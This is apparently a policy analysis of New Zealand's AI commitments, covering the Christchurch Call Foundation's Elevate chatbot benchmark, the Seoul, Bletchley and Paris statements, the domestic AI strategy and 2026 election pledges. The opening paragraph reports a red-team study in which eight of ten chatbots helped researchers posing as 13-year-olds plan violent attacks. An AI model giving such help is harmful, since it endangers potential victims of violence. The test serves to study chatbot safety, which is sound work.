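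The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested whether chatbots would help plan violent attacks. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, and eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. The eight included ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, whose makers had promised to support the Call. That promise doesn't guarantee a safe chatbot, though the test can't establish whether these products would have been worse without it.

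### Where venting ends and risk begins

People often complain to chatbots about politics, immigration or the opposite sex, and very few of them will hurt anyone. Jankowicz raised this objection with Rice, saying that critics might call it censorship if a chatbot treats someone who is only venting as a potential terrorist.

Rice accepted that there was no agreed boundary for what counts as harm. People in the workshops disagreed about it, and so did the judges when they scored the conversations, so the Foundation did not require a unanimous verdict. Rice thought the most dangerous choice would be to avoid discussing the boundary, and she described the benchmark as a first attempt that the Foundation would refine.

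A majority rule is a reasonable way to score conversations when judges disagree. Suppose five judges each have an independent 70% chance of failing a conversation. A majority would fail it about 84% of the time, but all five would do so only about 17% of the time. If the Foundation had required a unanimous vote to fail a conversation, chatbots could have passed many that most experts thought were unsafe.

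But the rule works poorly for borderline conversations. If each judge has a 40% chance of failing a conversation, a majority will fail it about 32% of the time, so the result depends heavily on which judges score it. A 3–2 vote also counts the same as a 5–0 vote, although a 5–0 vote is much better evidence of a problem. Publishing the split for each conversation would let readers separate the clear failures from the arguable ones.

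The choice of judges also matters because specialists who work with former extremists, though good at spotting early signs of danger, may see it more readily than a free speech lawyer or an ordinary user would. Their vote can decide how to score a conversation for the benchmark, but not how much risk a company should accept in return for letting people speak freely.

Rice wanted to understand how chatbots affect a person's motivation, but Elevate also can't measure that, because its simulated users have no real motivation. The benchmark can find replies that experts consider dangerous, but it can't establish that those replies make anyone more violent. The Algorithms Initiative's audits had a similar limitation.

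The attacks that the Foundation cites do not fill this gap either. Windeler and Rice mention the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which the attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan. OpenAI had banned the attacker from its platform but did not tell the police, although its safety team had recommended telling them. The case is a strong argument for better safeguards against using chatbots to plan attacks and for clearer rules about when to contact the police, but it is weaker evidence that chatbots radicalise people.

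### Ash's case for the older forums

A few weeks before that interview, Ash (2026) argued in *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety* that the rush to create new AI forums was leaving older ones short of attention and resources. Some bodies that deal with online harms had struggled to keep their participants or to cope with polarised politics. Ash thought the interest in AI was understandable, but these bodies already knew many of the problems well, such as safety, accountability and public trust. He wanted governments and companies to use the relationships they had built over years.

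Ash has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and he gives no figures for the shift in resources. The Foundation's first annual accounts don't suggest a shortage of money either, since it spent only about 60% of its income. However, a new charity may build up reserves, and the accounts end in March 2025. AI may even help the Foundation raise money, since Carnegie's description of the 2026 grant cites AI both as one reason extremist content spreads and as a way to detect it.

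His best example is the Crisis Response Protocol, a plan that governments and companies follow when an attack has an online element. Axios reports that it helped remove footage of the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo, New York. According to Witton, the Call also used its emergency protocol after the terrorist attack in New Lynn, Auckland. This work depends on officials and company staff knowing whom to contact, and a new AI forum would take time to build those contacts.

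Even here the record is mixed. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Ardern told Axios that companies had often not used the protocols "appropriately" and that some were moderating less because of job cuts. They faced no penalty under the Call, and Axios found that supporters had "virtually no reporting requirements". A company could therefore take credit for joining while cutting its safety staff. Axios also found that the latest progress report covered only Google and Microsoft.

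Wolbers thinks that asking companies to pay will help, because contributors will take the process more seriously. Her own example is not very reassuring. Meta had given more than $280 million to its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions and once employed Wolbers, but had implemented only 71% of the board's recommendations. The Call's commitments are much vaguer, and so little is reported that nobody can calculate a similar figure for them. A Foundation that relies on companies for money may also find it harder to criticise them.

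Elevate could help with the reporting problem if the Foundation repeats it and publishes each chatbot's scores. The public would then have a record of the chatbots' performance that the companies did not write, although platforms did take part in the workshops on the criteria. Elevate would have less effect on companies that don't care what the Foundation thinks, and only a binding law could do much about a company like Gab. Gab's chatbot recommended weapons and patrols in ISD's test, and Wolbers lists Gab among the less-moderated sites that extremists moved to when the large platforms tightened their rules.

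### How far the Call is still New Zealand policy

New Zealand is still bound politically, though not legally, by the commitments it made in 2019, and five government agencies share the work of meeting them. Those commitments remain government policy, but Elevate and the Foundation's other AI projects are not part of it. The government doesn't run the Foundation, and it stopped funding the Call before Elevate existed.

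The change has a practical drawback. In 2022 New Zealand officials could broker talks between Twitter and GPAI's researchers with a prime minister's backing. Ash and Ardern still have their contacts, but they now represent a charity. Luxon was friendly but rather distant in the joint statement, wishing Ardern and the Call well "as they evolve in the next phase of their development".

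## How do these commitments fit a domestic policy built on AI adoption?

The main aim of New Zealand's domestic AI policy since 2024 has been to get more businesses and public agencies to use AI under existing laws. The country's international commitments fit this policy fairly well, partly because they require little. They fit less well where they call for oversight, because New Zealand has no body dedicated to AI safety.

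### Adopting AI instead of building it

Judith Collins, then the science and technology minister, proposed the light-touch approach in MBIE's 2024 Cabinet paper. A Cabinet committee approved the paper in June, and the government published it in July. Under this approach, the government would consider new regulation only "to unlock innovation or address acute risks", and would rather update existing laws than pass a standalone AI Act. Collins argued that privacy, consumer protection and human rights laws already cover AI because they are mostly technology-neutral. She also thought rules based on "speculated harms" could be too broad and hurt productivity because AI has so many uses.

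International work had a supporting role. It would alert New Zealand to new risks, help it respond to cross-border problems such as election interference, and make it a "fast follower". AI initiatives were multiplying, so the committee told MFAT to lead advice on which ones to prioritise, according to MBIE's minute.

MBIE makes the economic case for adoption in the July 2025 strategy, subtitled "Investing with confidence". Developing a leading model often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires huge datasets, most of which large technology companies control. Economies of scale also favour bigger countries. New Zealand can use these models without paying the full cost of developing them, and spend its own money in areas where it has expertise, such as farming and health care.

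This is a convincing argument against competing with OpenAI or Google. The government spends about NZ$1.2 billion a year on its science, innovation and technology system, and a single leading model could use up much of that. The benefits of adoption are less certain. The strategy's headline figure, that generative AI could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038, comes from Microsoft, which sells AI products. In a 2024 survey, 68% of small and medium-sized businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, compared with 38% in a similar Australian survey.

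The strategy was also meant to improve New Zealand's image. MBIE's 2025 Cabinet paper points out that New Zealand was the only OECD country without an AI strategy and that this hurt its international rankings. Shane Reti, who had succeeded Collins as science minister, called the strategy "symbolically important". The strategy had no new funding of its own.

MBIE promises to keep working in "the most important global fora" and to favour international initiatives that serve national interests and have a real-world impact. It also wants collaboration to build skills at home "rather than creating dependency". That will be difficult because New Zealand plans to rely on other countries' models.

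MBIE claims that adopting the OECD AI Principles "does not require additional regulatory overlay beyond existing law". This is legally right because the Principles aren't binding, but they do ask governments to review their existing laws. In a comment included in the 2025 Cabinet paper, the Privacy Commissioner wrote that he was "yet to see" an analysis of where existing rules worked well and where they had gaps. He agreed that New Zealand did not need an AI-specific law at this stage, but he thought there were known regulatory gaps and suggested updating the Privacy Act.

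In the Cabinet paper, Reti also confuses the two halves of the OECD text. The "five main principles" he lists are the five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research, skills and an enabling policy environment. The strategy includes the values-based principles on rights, transparency, safety and accountability in a table, but it is structured around the recommendations, which makes it a better plan for promoting AI than for overseeing it.

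### From Seoul to the Paris Call

New Zealand joined its first AI summit declaration on 22 May 2024, when 27 countries and the European Union agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The governments recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, including those used but not developed in their countries. They planned to share testing methods through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", and to help work out when a model's risks become severe, for instance because it could help someone make a biological weapon or evade human oversight. The statement allows for countries' "different domestic capacities".

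In October 2024 New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration, almost a year after the British summit that produced it. The declaration calls on governments to identify shared risks from AI and develop risk-based policies. Collins announced the decision in the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, predicting that "important safety standards and pressure will be applied on the international stage". That expectation is sensible for a country that imports its AI, but it means relying on other governments to set most of the standards and apply most of the pressure.

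The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a broader statement on open, inclusive and sustainable AI. New Zealand appears to have signed it, although the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

Reti went to the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the first time a New Zealand minister had attended one of these meetings, according to MBIE's report on his travel. More than 100 countries took part. Reti spoke about practical uses of AI and endorsed the Delhi Declaration, which he described to Cabinet as a non-binding statement that AI development should be inclusive, accessible and safe. He wrote that this supported New Zealand's objective of "being present as international expectations for AI governance continue to form". That is a modest aim, and endorsing the declaration required very little of New Zealand.

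On 21 September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries backed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for safety tests before release, independent evaluations and more openness from companies, and proposed considering an international oversight mechanism. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* names only some of the signatories, including Australia and Canada, and does not mention New Zealand, so it isn't clear whether New Zealand signed.

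New Zealand was not among the original signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) gives a shorter list that also omits New Zealand, and reports that others can still sign.

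The Paris Call's signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish results that aren't sensitive, and share information about serious incidents. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and developers will make sure they can shut their models down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power. New Zealand's absence doesn't necessarily mean that it objected. It had held an election two days before the signing, and its caretaker governments normally avoid major new commitments.

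### Why the two halves might fit

Non-binding principles suit a small country that imports its most advanced AI. New Zealand would struggle to enforce a law about how American or Chinese companies train their models, and a company could withhold a product from such a small market. Alistair Knott, who wants more oversight, agrees that New Zealand doesn't need a home-grown AI Act to govern development inside multinational companies. In the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation in NZ* (2025), he argues that coalitions of countries are better placed to regulate that work and that New Zealand should play its part in them.

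The Principles may also help trade. MBIE describes them as a foundation for "interoperability", meaning that different countries' rules can work together. The 2025 Cabinet paper promises that New Zealand's rules will be "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD". This promise should reassure investors, but it caps regulation without setting a minimum. If Australia tightens its rules, New Zealand could keep much looser ones without breaking the promise, and exporters to Australia would have to meet the Australian rules anyway.

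The argument about public trust is weaker. Collins hoped that taking part in international talks would reassure New Zealanders. But New Zealand had adhered to the Principles for six years by the time of the 2025 Cabinet paper, and the Privacy Commissioner cited a 47-country survey in which four out of five New Zealanders did not think AI regulation was adequate. New Zealanders were also the least likely to have a high acceptance of AI. Probably few of them have heard of the Principles, and people who worry about weak regulation are unlikely to be much reassured by a voluntary text.

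The government also missed a chance to build trust. Collins had announced that it would consult the public on the strategy in 2025, but the Cabinet paper describes only "targeted consultation". Many of the groups consulted wanted more direct government intervention.

### What the commitments ask for that New Zealand lacks

The main gaps are in oversight and in knowing whether existing law is good enough:

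| Text | What it asks for | What New Zealand has |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | A review of policies and laws, with changes as appropriate | A promise to update laws as problems arise, but no analysis of the gaps that the Privacy Commissioner had seen by June 2025 |
| OECD AI Principles | A fair transition for workers | General training and welfare programmes, and an agreement with employers and unions to monitor workforce trends |
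| Seoul statement | Frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models | General laws and voluntary guidance |
| Seoul statement | Shared testing methods, through safety institutes or other institutions | No safety institute, though existing agencies could take part |
| Paris Call (not among the original signatories) | Safety standards that national authorities oversee | No dedicated AI authority |

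New Zealand isn't clearly breaking any of the commitments it has accepted. The Seoul statement comes closest to requiring something new, but it only "recognizes" a role for governments, and New Zealand has no frontier developers to supervise. New Zealand could describe its general laws and business guidance as a framework, but privacy and consumer law were not written to deal with a model that helps make weapons or evades human control. This gap in the law would be harder to ignore if New Zealand joined the Paris Call.

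Deepfakes are a more immediate test of whether existing law is enough. Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, told the Science Media Centre that the Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 can deal with some abusive content after the fact, but is poorly suited to tools that automate abuse or create synthetic sexual images. The offence of making an intimate visual recording requires the victim to be somewhere they could reasonably expect privacy, but a deepfake shows an event that never happened, so there is no such place. The OECD text calls for respect for privacy and human rights, which a technology-neutral law may fail to protect if it depends on there being a real recording.

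### The case for regulation, and the replies

In August 2025 more than 20 AI experts signed an open letter asking Luxon and Chris Hipkins, the Labour leader, to regulate AI better. Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington and the consultant Chris McGavin wrote the letter. They favour rules that become stricter as the risk increases, with far more rules for a facial recognition tool than for a spell checker. Lensen thinks the EU's AI Act is a good starting point but more complex than New Zealand needs. He and McGavin run an AI consultancy that could gain work from new rules, though not all the other signatories share that interest.

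Business groups had welcomed the strategy in July. In the Auckland Business Chamber's *New AI Strategy A Confidence Boost For Kiwi Business*, chief executive Simon Bridges said it "cuts through the fog" for small firms that didn't know where to start. RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025) reported that Richard Wagstaff, president of the Council of Trade Unions, thought the light-touch approach would not protect workers from job losses or AI surveillance.

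Both sides say they want certainty. Bridges thinks the strategy provides it, while McGavin thinks a lack of clear regulation has probably held innovation back. They are partly talking about different things. A business that is promised light regulation can expect that new rules are unlikely, but it still doesn't know how the Privacy Act applies to the chatbot it wants to buy. MBIE's guidance for businesses may help with that, although it is voluntary and can't settle a dispute.

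Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, warned that companies may leave countries with strict rules for more permissive ones. That risk is a stronger objection to rules on developing models than to rules on using them. A hospital in Auckland can't move abroad to avoid a law on medical AI, though its supplier might stop selling to it.

In April 2026 Lensen, Plaut and colleagues proposed a version of the Christchurch Call for responsible AI, in which New Zealand would work with like-minded countries to press large companies to adopt watermarking, human oversight, bias audits and environmental reporting. They argued that New Zealand's reputation for integrity would help, and that local companies could benefit from being known for trustworthy AI.

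The Christchurch Call is only partly encouraging as a precedent. New Zealand brought governments and companies together, but it did so two months after a massacre that one of those companies had unintentionally broadcast. The Call also covered only terrorist and violent extremist content, and companies promised to report publicly on how much of it they removed. A general campaign for responsible AI would be much broader, have less urgency behind it and compete with the summits, GPAI and the Paris Call. It would have a better chance if it asked for one specific thing that companies could report on, such as giving the public free access to AI detectors.

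### An AI office

Knott supported the open letter's call for a national oversight body. He thought it could coordinate New Zealand's part in international talks and help Parliament notice when a bill affects AI. His example was a bill to make search engines negotiate payments to news publishers. Google's AI summaries had made the bill more important, because they use publishers' content and keep readers away from the publishers' sites, but he thought neither side of Parliament had properly recognised this.

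Knott also said that New Zealand was "absent from some important international discussions" because it had no AI safety institute. He is well placed to know this from his work with GPAI, though he didn't name the discussions. One likely example is the international network for AI measurement and evaluation, which the Paris Call says could help make countries' test results easier to compare. The Seoul statement lets governments work through "other relevant institutions", so New Zealand could send officials from an existing agency. But they could contribute little on testing unless the agency had people who test models.

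The argument returned in September 2026, after the heads of AI companies called for international cooperation to slow AI development. In *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, Mitchell (2026) reports that New Zealand researchers thought a global agreement would be hard to reach and wanted a national office or institute instead. Lensen doubted that the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits had produced the change needed. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, Tribe (2026) reports that Lensen suggested an alliance with other middle powers and an institute like Australia's. Mudgway warned against centring the debate on frontier models when deepfakes were already hurting people.

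New Zealand probably needs an office that coordinates policy more than an institute that tests models. A small staff of lawyers and policy advisers could review the law on deepfakes. Testing frontier models requires scarce technical experts and access to the companies' systems, and larger countries already do it. New Zealand could still specialise in tests that others are unlikely to run, such as how well models handle te reo Māori, the Māori language.

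### The 2026 election

On 9 September, a few days before those comments, Labour had promised to set up an AI office. It accused the National-led government of leaving too many decisions to large technology companies in its *Making AI work for NZ* (2026). According to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026), the office would sit in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, coordinate policy and develop standards, and a senior minister would be responsible for AI. Labour also promised to ban non-consensual deepfake pornography, give a planned online safety regulator a wider role, and align its standards with Australia's.

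This would address several of the gaps in oversight, but Labour planned to set up the office with existing resources, and its technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, could not say what the wider plan would cost. The reported plan doesn't mention testing models, so the office might give New Zealand a clearer voice abroad without much technical expertise to support it.

Other parties disagreed about whether New Zealand needed an AI office or regulator. But the six that had published AI policies agreed that new data centres should bring their own electricity, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026).

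The election on 7 November left the governing parties, National, ACT and New Zealand First, with 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. They need the Opportunity Party's support to stay in power, according to The Irish Times' *Ruling coalition fails to win majority in New Zealand election* (2026). Luxon said on 27 November that formal negotiations would begin and could take time, interest.co.nz's *National leader Christopher Luxon says formal negotiations will begin, could be challenging* (2026) reports.

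One of Opportunity's five bottom lines for the coalition talks is to keep New Zealand in the Paris Agreement and protect the Climate Change Commission, according to News Wire's *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom* (2026). At the end of November there was no coalition agreement and no sign of a new AI policy, so the 2025 strategy still applied.
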